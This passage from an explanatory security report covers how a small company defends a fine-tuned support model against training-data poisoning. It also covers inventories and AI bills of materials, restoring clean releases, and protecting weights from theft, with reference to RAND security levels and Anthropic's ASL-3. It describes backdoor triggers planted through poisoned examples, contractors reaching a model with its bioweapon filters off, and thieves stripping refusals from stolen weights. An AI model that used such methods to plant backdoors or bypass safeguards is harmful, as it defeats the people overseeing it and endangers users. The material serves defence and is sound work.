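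Removing duplicates helps against an attacker who pastes one text a thousand times, but language models can now write a thousand different versions just as easily. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of their poisoned documents in this way. In the comment experiment, removing duplicate documents did not change how much poison survived.

Holding data back works well when people are watching the source. Volunteers revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes on average, so even a one-day delay would remove most of it. Waiting does little for an old blog whose comments nobody reads. It can increase the risk if the developer has only a list of addresses, because more domains expire in the meantime. The safest order is to download the data immediately, hash it and then hold the copy back.

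Retraining without the poisoned data is the most thorough remedy, but the developer must first identify that data. The computing required also varies widely. The brand experiment's largest model, with only 1.3 billion parameters, took about nine hours to train on four servers of high-end chips, and large commercial models need vastly more. A company that has only fine-tuned a model can go back to the original weights and repeat the fine-tuning. This takes much less computing than training a model from scratch, and is more reliable than trying to remove the backdoor by training the poisoned version further on clean data.

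Filtering and removing duplicates take few enough resources to do every time, and a developer should wait before using new data whenever it can manage without the newest. Since poisoned data can get past all three measures, the developer also needs to limit what the model can do. Hu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

### Checking the 200,000 support messages

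Suppose each of the company's 200,000 messages comes with the reply an employee sent. Fine-tuning trains the model to write the reply when given the message. An attacker who poses as a customer can write anything in the message but does not control the reply, so poisoning this data is harder than poisoning a web page.

The attacker could still try to influence the employees' replies, for example by sending complaints that nearly always get a refund and putting the same odd phrase in each one. The model might then learn to promise a refund whenever it sees the phrase. Souly and colleagues did not test an attacker who controls only half of each example, so it is unclear how many messages this would take. If it took 250, they would make up one in 800 messages.

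Reading a random sample would probably not reveal them. An employee who reads 500 messages has about a 47% chance of seeing even one of the 250, and it would look like an ordinary complaint. The company can do better by making it expensive to contribute many messages and by looking for patterns across them:

1. Copy the archive on a fixed date, with each message's number, customer account and time of arrival. Hash the copy and make it read-only.
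2. Keep only messages that belong to a real order, and at most five from each customer. An attacker then needs 50 paying accounts to supply 250 examples.
3. Delete attachments, text that is invisible on screen, and any customer's words quoted inside an employee's reply. Otherwise the attacker controls part of what the model learns to write.
4. Remove near-duplicates. Then search for unusual phrases that only a few accounts use, and compare the replies those accounts received.
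5. Leave out the most recent two months, so that fake accounts and disputed payments have time to come to light.
6. Have a second employee approve the final list before training starts.

The second step would leave out people who ask questions before buying, because they have no order number. The company could add a few hundred of their conversations by hand. It should also avoid having another company's model write extra example replies, because those replies could carry a hidden preference that no check of the text would reliably find.

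Once the tool is in use, the company can collect customers' ratings of the replies and employees' edits to the drafts. It should leave the ratings out of training, because an attacker can give top ratings to replies they want the model to repeat. Employees' edits are more trustworthy, but a tired employee will sometimes approve a bad draft, and the model would then learn from its own mistake. The company should therefore mark which archived replies began as drafts and repeat all six steps before each new round of fine-tuning.

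ETSI's general provision on audit trails covers this archive, although its provision on public sources doesn't, because the messages are private. If the company's payment provider reports in March that 30 accounts were fraudulent, an engineer can use the audit trail to look up those accounts' messages, see which versions of the model were trained on them, delete them from the dataset and fine-tune the original model again.

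## Keeping an inventory and being able to restore it

To trace 30 fraudulent accounts through its models, the 40-person company needs an inventory, which lists its datasets and models and where every copy is. The inventory comes before most other protection because nobody can restrict access to a copy they have forgotten. Suppose an engineer copied the support archive to a rented server for a test and left it there. Even if the company encrypted its main server and limited who could log in, all 200,000 messages would still be exposed on the rented one. The Critical Security Controls, a general checklist of defences that ETSI also publishes, start with an inventory of an organisation's assets.

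### What to list

Under provision 5.2.1-1 of EN 304 223, developers, system operators and data custodians shall maintain "a comprehensive inventory of their assets", including how those assets depend on each other. Under provision 5.2.1-2, they shall also have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure the assets and manage their versions. ETSI does not define "comprehensive" in the standard. NCSC and CISA count user feedback and assessments as assets, along with models and data. Assessments belong on the list because an attacker could use a report on how a model fails to make it fail.

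The company's inventory could fit in a spreadsheet:

| Asset | Owner | Location | Version | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Lead engineer | Internal store | February release | Nothing the company controls |
| Adapted model and its checkpoints | Lead engineer | Internal store, drafting server | 1.3 | Original model, August dataset, training script |
| Fine-tuning dataset | Head of support | Read-only folder | August 2026 | Support archive |
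| System prompt | Head of support | Code repository | 22 | Adapted model 1.3 |
| Scripts and libraries | Lead engineer | Code repository, package store | Release 1.3 | Outside packages |
| Logs of messages and drafts | Office manager | Log server | One file a day | Drafting tool |
| Test results | Lead engineer | Internal store | Tests of 1.3 | Adapted model 1.3, test messages |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the training program saves during training. Checkpoints are easy to overlook because the program creates them automatically, but each one is a working model that someone could steal. The last column is most useful after an incident. If the August dataset turns out to contain poisoned messages, staff can use that column to trace the dataset to version 1.3 of the model, and from there to the prompt and the tests.

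ETSI's guide to applying the provisions, TR 104 128, suggests different tools for different assets. Git, a program that records changes to text files, suits prompts and code. A model registry records changes to weights, which are too large for Git to handle well. The guide also recommends keeping a copy of each release's software packages in an internal store, since an outside registry may later delete a version the company needs. A small company can manage with Git, one well-guarded folder and the spreadsheet.

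### The bill of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. Unlike an inventory, it does not record where the developer keeps its copies of those components or who looks after them.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published on 29 July with 17 partner agencies, sets a baseline for all software. Eight of its 17 data fields describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it, when and with what tool. The 2021 edition covered only a product's top-level components, but the new one also covers every component nested inside them. This is so that when a flaw is reported in a component that isn't on a product's list, a customer can conclude that the product is not affected.

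This baseline fits AI imperfectly. CISA lets authors leave out files that contain no code, which could exclude a dataset and arguably a file of weights. For anything specific to AI, it refers readers to the G7, whose Cybersecurity Working Group had published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements* in May 2026. That document's 50 elements are voluntary, supplement the general ones and fall into seven clusters. It grew out of the group's 2025 outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*.

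| Cluster | Elements | What it records | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list's author, signature, date, format and tool | Is this list genuine and current? |
| System level | 9 | Components, producer, version, data flows, intended use | Where do customers' messages go? |
| Models | 13 | Version, hash, ancestry, training method, limitations, licence | Which of our models descend from the one in the news? |
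| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity, statistics, licence | Did we train on the altered data? |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software needed to run the system, link to a hardware list | Do we run the faulty library? |
| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certificates, security contact details, links to known flaws | What protections does the producer report? |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test scores, uptime, speed and similar measures | Is the system behaving normally? |

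The models and datasets clusters add the most, because an ordinary SBOM has no place for a model's lineage or for how a dataset was collected and labelled. The G7 also allows several producers for one model, since one company may train it and another fine-tune it, whereas the general baseline allows only one producer per component. Performance indicators fit less well in an SBOM, because uptime changes every day and a recorded figure is soon out of date.

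None of the 50 elements in the G7's list covers the system prompt, although changing the prompt can change a system's behaviour as much as changing the model. The group also considered and rejected an element for how autonomously a system acts, partly because countries may handle autonomy through safety rules. A developer therefore can't use the list as its whole inventory. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, says the list will probably change as AI develops.

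Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Both are open formats that people and programs can read. The G7 does not prescribe either.

### An entry for the company's model

In condensed form, with invented names and shortened hashes, the company's entry might contain:

| | Base model | Adapted model | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Example-8B, February 2026 | Reply-drafter 1.3 | Support-pairs, August 2026 |
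| Supplier | The model's maker, from its own account | The company | The company, exported from the support-desk program |
| Derived from | Unknown to the author | Example-8B and Support-pairs | Customers' messages up to 30 June 2026 |
| SHA-256 hash | 4be1…90c7 | a83d…17f2 | 0c96…5ebd |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, as stated by the maker | Internal use, base model's terms still apply | None, contains personal data |

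Many model pages on Hugging Face already have fields like these. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-SuperNova-Lite, whose page names its licence, the model it was fine-tuned from and its training dataset.

The words "unknown to the author" matter because CISA wants authors to distinguish what they don't know from what they are withholding, and an empty field could mean either. The licence listed for a model may also be misleading, since its maker can attach a permissive licence even if the training data came with stricter terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) therefore advises developers to look up the licences of the declared datasets and to treat a conflict or a missing declaration as a risk.

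### Audit trails and prompt logs

A bill of materials describes a system at one moment, so finding out how it got that way requires a history. Under provision 5.2.4-1, developers shall keep a clear audit trail of the system's design and of their plans for maintaining it after deployment, and should make it available to system operators and data custodians. ETSI suggests short records of each design decision. The company might record that it chose a text-only model in March because attackers can hide instructions in images. An engineer who joins two years later and wants to turn on attachments would then know what to check first.

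Provision 5.2.4-1.1 recommends documenting the system's data sources, intended scope, limitations, guardrails and failure modes, along with retention periods and review frequency. NCSC and CISA recommend documenting much the same information, and suggest putting it in an SBOM or in model cards and data cards, which are standard information sheets for models and datasets.

Prompts need a change history too. Suppose an employee shortens the company's system prompt and deletes the line "Never promise a refund". A week later, someone notices that drafts are promising refunds. Without a log, the engineers may suspect poisoned data and spend days searching the archive, when a log would let them see that the first bad draft came an hour after the edit. ETSI recommends recording the date, the user and a description of each change, and sending an alert when someone edits a prompt that acts as a guardrail.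 The log should also keep the full old text, since a description isn't enough to restore a prompt. Git keeps this text automatically.

Provision 5.2.4-3 only recommends the prompt log, but provision 5.1.2-3 says the audit trail "shall" cover the life cycle of prompts as well as models and datasets. A developer claiming to follow the standard would struggle to meet that requirement without recording changes to its prompts, so it should treat the log as compulsory.

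### Restoring a known good state

NCSC and CISA expect a developer to be able to "restore to a known good state in the event of compromise" and to keep offline backups of critical resources. ETSI recommends that system operators be able to restore a known good state, and requires both developers and operators to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. Testing matters because a backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or unreadable.

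Restoring only one part of the system, such as the weights, can break it. Suppose version 1.3 of the company's model writes a marker where the refund amount belongs, and the program fills in the figure. If an engineer restores the older program but keeps the new model, employees will see drafts with markers instead of amounts. So the company should save everything that worked together as one release: weights, configuration files, system prompt, filter settings, program code and libraries. It should also save the dataset and training script, which it would need to build a corrected model. If the system looks up documents before answering, the company also needs copies of those documents and of the index that finds them. At 16 gigabytes per model, ten releases take up 160 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

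It is harder to establish that a saved version is good than that it is old. Ordinary tests do not reveal a backdoor, so the engineers have to work out when the compromise began and choose a version from before then. They cannot rely on the date they discovered it, because the attacker may have had access for months by then.

| What happened | Version to restore | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a finished model file | Any copy that matches the hash recorded after training | Copying a file |
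| Someone changed the system prompt | The prompt from before the change | Reverting one edit |
| Poisoned messages entered the August dataset | The last model trained only on earlier datasets | Restoring the whole earlier release |
| An intruder had access to the training server | The last release from before the earliest sign of access | Rebuilding the server, then restoring |
| The base model has a backdoor | None of the company's versions | Choosing another base model and fine-tuning again |

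Checkpoints from the poisoned training run rarely help, because training programs usually shuffle the examples. If 250 poisoned examples are scattered at random among 200,000, the first will on average be about the 800th example in the run. With 64 examples in each training step, that is step 13 of roughly 3,100, so a program that saves a checkpoint every 500 steps will not have saved a clean one. Checkpoints are more useful to developers who train on new data in the order it arrives and record which data each checkpoint was trained on.

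If no clean version exists, the developer has to train the model again, a possibility ETSI warns about. For the company, this takes little computing time. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. If each message and its reply come to 300 tokens, one pass through 200,000 of these pairs takes about 2.9 billion billion calculations, or two hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion a second. Employees will need far longer to repeat the data checks and security tests. If the maker of the base model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the same chip would need 57 years to repeat that training. The maker would therefore use thousands of chips, and it has much more reason than the company to keep clean checkpoints.

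Restoring an old version also brings back its weaknesses. If the attacker got in through an unpatched library, the engineers have to patch it before they reconnect the restored system. An old dataset may contain messages that customers have since asked the company to delete, so the company needs a separate list of deletions to reapply after every restore.

### Technical debt

Gaps in these records are often a form of technical debt, in which developers depart from best practice to get a quick result that creates problems later. NCSC and CISA want developers to identify and manage this debt from the start, though they do not consider it bad in itself. They expect AI projects to have a lot of it, because teams work fast and the field has few settled protocols and interfaces.

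For example, to save an afternoon, an engineer at the company fine-tunes version 1.2 on top of version 1.1 instead of starting again from the original model, and doesn't record the change. Six months later, the company finds poisoned messages in the dataset for version 1.1. The inventory lists version 1.2 as descended directly from the original model, so everyone assumes it is clean. Version 1.3, built on 1.2 in the same way, has the same problem. The company can no longer tell which versions are safe.

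The same thing happens on a large scale between companies. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that uploaders to Hugging Face leave more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. The reuse method states whether someone fine-tuned, compressed or merged an earlier model. Omitting it saves the uploader time but creates what the paper calls a "transparency debt" for the people who download the model. This is worse than most technical debt because the uploader, who could fill in the missing information, has little reason to do so.

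### How complete the records are

The largest study so far, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covers the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. It used an open-source tool from the security group OWASP that builds a CycloneDX bill of materials from each model's page and scores the result out of 100.

The average score of 54 overstates how complete the bills were, because the tool awards points for structural fields that it fills in itself. Even the lowest score was 46.6. Fields that depend on someone having documented the model were much less complete. About 39% of the bills named a training dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% contained a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 had a substantive one.

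The tool probably caused some of the gaps. It recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although this is a standard heading on model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Studies that used other methods also found gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a review of 100 model cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test scores and computing needs, but several topics critical to transparency each appeared in fewer than half.

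Less popular models are worse documented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, most of them with few users. Only 29.6% had a base model listed, and only 7.1% had a training dataset listed. The dataset figure is more worrying because every model has training data, while some have no base model to list.

Erfan and colleagues found that 49% of models with both a research paper and a declared dataset also came with a statement of their limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. A developer choosing a model can check for a linked paper in seconds and use it as a reasonable first filter, though having a paper does not make the model safe.

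### Objections to keeping the lists

Such lists can go out of date. CISA asks for a new SBOM with every release and a correction whenever someone finds an error, but a busy team will forget unless the process is automatic. The company's training script can write the entry when it saves a model, and its server can block any model without one. Erfan and colleagues describe a tool, AIBoMGen, that creates and signs a bill of materials during training. Automation helps less with cloud services. CISA concedes that some change so often that a new list for each change could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

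The effort required is a weaker objection than it was. The OWASP tool produced nearly 98,000 bills of materials from public pages, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) explores having a language model draft the documentation. But neither method can recover a fact that nobody recorded, such as which messages an engineer removed by hand. The engineer could note this in a minute on the day, but it may be impossible to reconstruct a year later. The larger difficulty is that the people who do the work aren't the ones who benefit. According to *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), people who publish models would rather have improvements in efficiency and version standards, while those who use the models want better documentation. Customers can give publishers a reason to do the work by insisting on an SBOM before buying, and so can the EU law that requires one for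 many digital products.

Developers also worry that a detailed SBOM could reveal a valuable data source to a competitor or an outdated library to an attacker. CISA suggests limiting who receives the SBOM and marking what is withheld, but warns that customers may treat an SBOM without essential details as incomplete. This is a fair compromise for SBOMs. An internal inventory is more sensitive because an intruder could use it to find everything valuable, so the company should restrict access to it and keep passwords and API keys out of it.

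The most serious objection to these lists is that nobody reads them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that an SBOM for AI does not improve security by itself and has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This already works for ordinary software. When news of the malicious LiteLLM versions broke in March 2026, a developer with an up-to-date SBOM could search it for the two version numbers and know within minutes whether to change its passwords. Models are harder to trace because the tools for doing so are far less mature and publishers often don't name the base model. The company can at least make sure that someone uses its own list. Once a year, an engineer who did not build the system could pick an old message at random, find every model trained on it, and restore the last release that was not trained on it.

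## Protecting model weights, data and logs from theft

The backups that let a company restore an old release also give a thief more copies to steal. The owner may not notice a theft, because the original files stay in place. Restoring a backup afterwards does not remove the thief's copy.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites an estimate of $78 million for GPT-4. To run the model, the thief needs only its design, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computers, at an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also avoids the owner's filters and monitoring, which run on the owner's servers, and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

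Stolen training data harms the people it describes and may reveal trade secrets, such as how a company prices repairs. An attacker who reads a system prompt learns what the defences are. For example, if the prompt requires a manager to approve refunds over £50, the attacker can avoid that check by asking for £49.

Logs contain whatever customers typed and record which attacks worked. NCSC and CISA tell developers to treat logs as sensitive and to protect them from tampering as well as disclosure, since an intruder who can edit logs can erase evidence of the attack. Safety assessments and model outputs also need protection. Assessments show where a system is weak, and a draft reply to a complaint about a medical device is as private as the complaint.

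### What has leaked

Since 2025, some AI companies have exposed data by leaving it publicly accessible online. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats, and DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files, including a draft blog post, at public web addresses.

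In another case, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few people at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get an API key. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April 2026. They used models unrelated to their work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. This may be the same episode as the forum members' access to Mythos Preview in April, although the accounts differ on how they got in.

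The contractors had access to a powerful model without some of its filters, which is much of what a thief of weights would want. But Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, which would have been impossible if the contractors had copied the weights. Anthropic found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

RAND counted only one known leak of a leading model's weights by 2024, or arguably two, citing reports about Meta and Mistral. This is weak evidence that weights are safe, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

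### What counts as proportionate

Provision 5.2.1-4 of EN 304 223 requires developers, system operators, data custodians and end-users to protect sensitive data, such as training and test data, from unauthorised access. It refers to the clause on supply chains for details, but that clause contains none. ETSI seems to have swapped two cross-references, because the next provision refers to the clause on infrastructure for rules on open source.

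Provision 5.2.1-4.2 adds a duty to apply "proportionate protections" to training data and weights that could be confidential, but doesn't define the term. To apply it, a developer has to decide who would want the asset and how much harm they could do with it, and then spend accordingly. ETSI lets system operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk. That works for trade secrets, but a leaked support archive mostly harms customers, who had no say in how much risk the company would accept.

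The 40-person company needs to protect the base model it downloaded from tampering, because someone who altered its copy could change every reply. It can do this by keeping the file in a read-only folder and recording its hash. The file doesn't need to be secret, since anyone can get the same one from its maker. The version adapted on customers' messages may need both secrecy and protection from tampering, because it can repeat what it learned from them.

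| Asset | What a thief learns | Need for secrecy | Protection that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original open-weight model | Nothing new | None | Read-only copy, hash |
| Adapted model | Product rules, perhaps customers' details | Depends on what it memorised | The same, plus encryption and two named users |
| Archive and fine-tuning dataset | Names, addresses, complaints | High | Encryption, few readers, an alert on bulk export |
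| System prompt | Refund limits and other rules | Moderate | Restricted access, no passwords in the text |
| Logs | Customers' messages, attacks that worked | High | Separate server, early deletion |
| Test results | Attacks that still work | High until someone fixes the fault | Restricted folder |

The company can test the uncertain entry. ETSI recommends checking whether a model's outputs let people reconstruct its training data. Staff could give the adapted model the first half of each of a few hundred old messages and see how often it completes them with a real name or address. If it does so even occasionally, the weights should have the same protection as the archive. A clean result is only moderately reassuring, because a thief with the weights can try far more prompts than the staff did. NCSC and CISA mention techniques that give a theoretical guarantee of privacy, but warn that these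 can be difficult or expensive to apply.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's five security levels for model weights are the main attempt to specify exactly how much protection is proportionate. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which attackers could use each one. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
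|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Second factor at login, access controls, updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights on servers only, tracking of copies, outside testers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Few central copies, tools that make copying hard, approval by two people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, sealed processing, four independent layers of defence |
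| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from other networks, eight independent layers |

"Independent" means that each layer should hold even if every other layer has failed. RAND asks for so many layers at SL5, the highest level, because a capable state may know of several flaws that no one else does. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a developer that plans only for criminals may not have considered them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve.

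A developer can use these levels to look up what stopping a particular kind of attacker would probably take, but not to determine which attackers a model will attract. The levels rest on expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on SL4 and SL5, where some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer's claim to meet SL2 therefore has a much clearer meaning than a claim to meet SL4.

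RAND wrote the security levels for model weights that take up terabytes. The 40-person company could use SL2 as a checklist for its server, but some measures at the higher levels work only because the files are so large.

### What the leading developers say they have reached

In May 2025, Anthropic put its most capable model under protections it calls ASL-3. It described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3 but covers fewer insiders. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's influence (Anthropic, 2026). It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence.

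Anthropic once planned a standard, ASL-4, that would protect weights from states, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company only to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed for new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the reasoning is that a company that met the old commitments while its rivals did not might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would make the world less safe. The argument has some force, but every other developer can use it too, in which case none would adopt the stronger protections first.

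In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its target date for broadly hardening its internal systems is months later, on 1 July 2027.

Other developers' plans are less specific or less ambitious. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Google DeepMind's planning went no higher than SL4, which it reserved for AI that could do AI research almost unaided. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 developers whose policies cover weight security, but a policy may still be weak. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

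*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 overall, which would leave them exposed to theft by states. This is a plausible estimate, but an outsider's. The companies do not publish their levels, so a speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, also had to estimate them.

Some critics doubt even the SL3 claim. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised to resist corporate espionage teams, which must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies run Anthropic's models in their data centres, and it is hard to keep a secret from whoever owns the hardware. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not provide the isolation SL4 needs. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic meets its own, lower standard without seeing its agreements and controls.

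### Copies, keys and approvals

The first measure is to keep fewer copies of the weights. According to the FAR.AI talk, researchers' laptops still sometimes hold weights. RAND rules this out from SL2 upwards. At SL3, the developer keeps weights in a few central places, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new copy.

Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone steals a disk or a backup, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. It does much less against an intruder who has logged in to an engineer's account, because the system decrypts the files for that account. It also doesn't protect the weights while the model is running, because the chip needs them decrypted.

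Confidential computing is meant to close that last gap. The processor sets aside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. This area creates its own key, decrypts the weights inside, runs only code that auditors have approved and signed, and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step. In mid-2024, however, the versions for AI chips did not protect against someone with physical access to the machine, so they offered poor protection against a data centre's owner.

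Two-person approval stops a dishonest engineer, or an attacker with one stolen login, from opening the weights alone. Anthropic uses it for access to weights. It fails if the software has a "force" option that lets one person proceed alone, or if someone can reach the files by another route. An attacker might also control two employees' computers and use one to approve the other's request overnight. At SL4, RAND therefore calls for at least 24 hours between proposing and accepting a change to the code that guards the weights, to give other people a chance to object. In the 40-person company, the lead engineer and the head of support could approve each other's requests to export the archive, which would take them a few minutes a month.

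### Limiting what can leave

A developer can also cap how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Leading models are so large that a slow connection turns a theft into a long operation. At 1 MB per second:

| What leaves | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The company's support archive | 240 MB | 4 minutes |
| 8-billion-parameter model, two bytes per parameter | 16 GB | 4.4 hours |
| The same model, compressed to four bits per parameter | 4 GB | 1.1 hours |
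| Model with a trillion parameters, two bytes each | 2 TB | 23 days |
| The same model, compressed to four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 5.8 days |
| A tenth of the 2 TB | 200 GB | 2.3 days |

The last row uses a cautious assumption suggested by RAND, that a thief needs to remove no more than a tenth of the weights' full size. RAND's reasons are that four-bit versions still perform decently, part of a model may be enough to be dangerous, and thieves may find further ways to reduce how much they need to take. This assumption cuts the 23 days to little more than two.

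The cap only delays theft, so its value depends on how soon someone notices the intruder. A thief who stays hidden for 90 days at 1 MB per second can remove 7.8 TB, almost four full copies. RAND's limits are far tighter. At SL4, all the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5% of the weights' size. For a 2 TB model, this comes to 3 KB per second, and even the 200 GB version would take two years to remove. The SL3 limit is 1%, but it applies to only one of the ways researchers can work with the weights, whereas the SL4 limit covers every connection.

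RAND's experts disagreed fiercely about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. The arithmetic supports both sides. A limit of three kilobytes per second allows about 800 tokens of text per second, enough to answer perhaps a few dozen users at once, so a popular chatbot could not run behind it. A research server could, if researchers took away only charts and summaries. Even there, the developer also needs a cap on the total, which matters more than each person's share. RAND suggests that each approved researcher might get 1 GB a month, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 GB would leave in a year, more than a compressed copy of the trillion-parameter model.

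Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, which it called "preliminary" in 2025, work partly as an alarm. When outgoing traffic looks unusual, its systems can block it. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish the theft before someone noticed. It also says introducing the limits forced it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

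For the 40-person company, a limit of 1 MB per second would be nearly useless, because its most sensitive asset is also one of its smallest. But the drafting server sends only text, and 300 drafts a day of 2 KB each come to 600 KB. The company could block anything above 10 MB a day, except backups to a known address, and send an alert. Stealing the uncompressed archive would then take 24 days, and stealing even the four-bit model would take more than a year. If the company stored its fine-tuning as a separate adaptation layer of, say, 100 MB, a thief could download the base model from its maker and would need to steal only that layer, which would take ten days.

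### Insiders

Employees who need the weights for work can already get past many of these controls. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a serious risk, but SL2 does not address them. At SL3, researchers get tools that let them run or train a model without reading its weights. These tools are hard to design because even a function that returns a single weight could let an engineer copy the model by calling it billions of times.

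RAND also recommends that at most 100 people be able to run their own code on the weights behind a limit on outgoing data, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. It advises screening people with access every six months and making it easy to report worries about a colleague. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. The figure does not show how many innocent colleagues also behaved oddly, so the response to a report should begin with a conversation rather than an accusation.

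Some developers plant fake weights where employees have no legitimate reason to look and raise an alarm if anyone opens them. Anthropic included this in its plans for ASL-3, though RAND notes that many experts think such traps are ineffective. By January 2027, Anthropic also aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Those records would also be valuable to a thief, so they would need at least as much protection as ordinary logs.

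### How much secrecy research can bear

Strict security slows research, and experts disagree about how much slowdown to accept. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better tools narrow the disagreement, because researchers who can run experiments without reading the weights lose little from restricted access. But much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access, so SL3 would restrict some safety research too.

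Anthropic is trying to measure how much network isolation reduces productivity. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments under extreme security, tested real workloads in them, and planned to isolate some of the systems that run its models soon. It has not published its measurements, and it gave less attention to physical security in the prototype. Still, measurements are a better basis for a decision than the estimates RAND's experts had to rely on.

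Know-how is harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the methods that make models better. A thief can learn some of these methods from a short conversation or a glance at a screen, which limits on outgoing data cannot prevent. The main remedy proposed is compartmentalisation, in which each researcher learns only what the job requires. At the higher levels this can mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Researchers who cannot talk freely will repeat one another's mistakes, so a developer should reserve such treatment for the few methods that would significantly change what a rival or a hostile state could do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice of methods to each organisation.

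Publishing weights gives up secrecy altogether. For someone who wants to misuse a model, publication and theft have the same result, and neither can be undone. In a statement on open-weight models, Anthropic lists misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks as a secondary concern. It worries more about authoritarian governments having powerful AI, whether or not their models are open.

Publishing model weights also has security benefits. The 40-person company can keep its customers' messages on its own server only because someone published a model, and Microsoft's backdoor scanner works only for people who have the weights. RAND would base the decision to publish on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. By that test, the case for publishing is strong for an 8-billion-parameter model that drafts emails, and much weaker for a model whose developer says that only filters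 on its own servers keep the model from helping people make weapons.

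## Hardening the development environment

Engineers train models on machines where they also write code, read data and run experiments. An intruder on those machines may be able to alter the training data, copy the model's weights and find the keys to other systems. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* therefore lists the development environment separately from the digital assets inside it.

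### What the environment contains, and why it is loose

| Part | What people use it for | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Running code in small pieces, with the results underneath | The saved file keeps the results, which may include a key or customers' messages |
| Code repository | Storing code and its earlier versions | A key stays in the history after someone deletes it |
| Build pipeline | Testing and packaging code automatically | It holds keys that can publish software |
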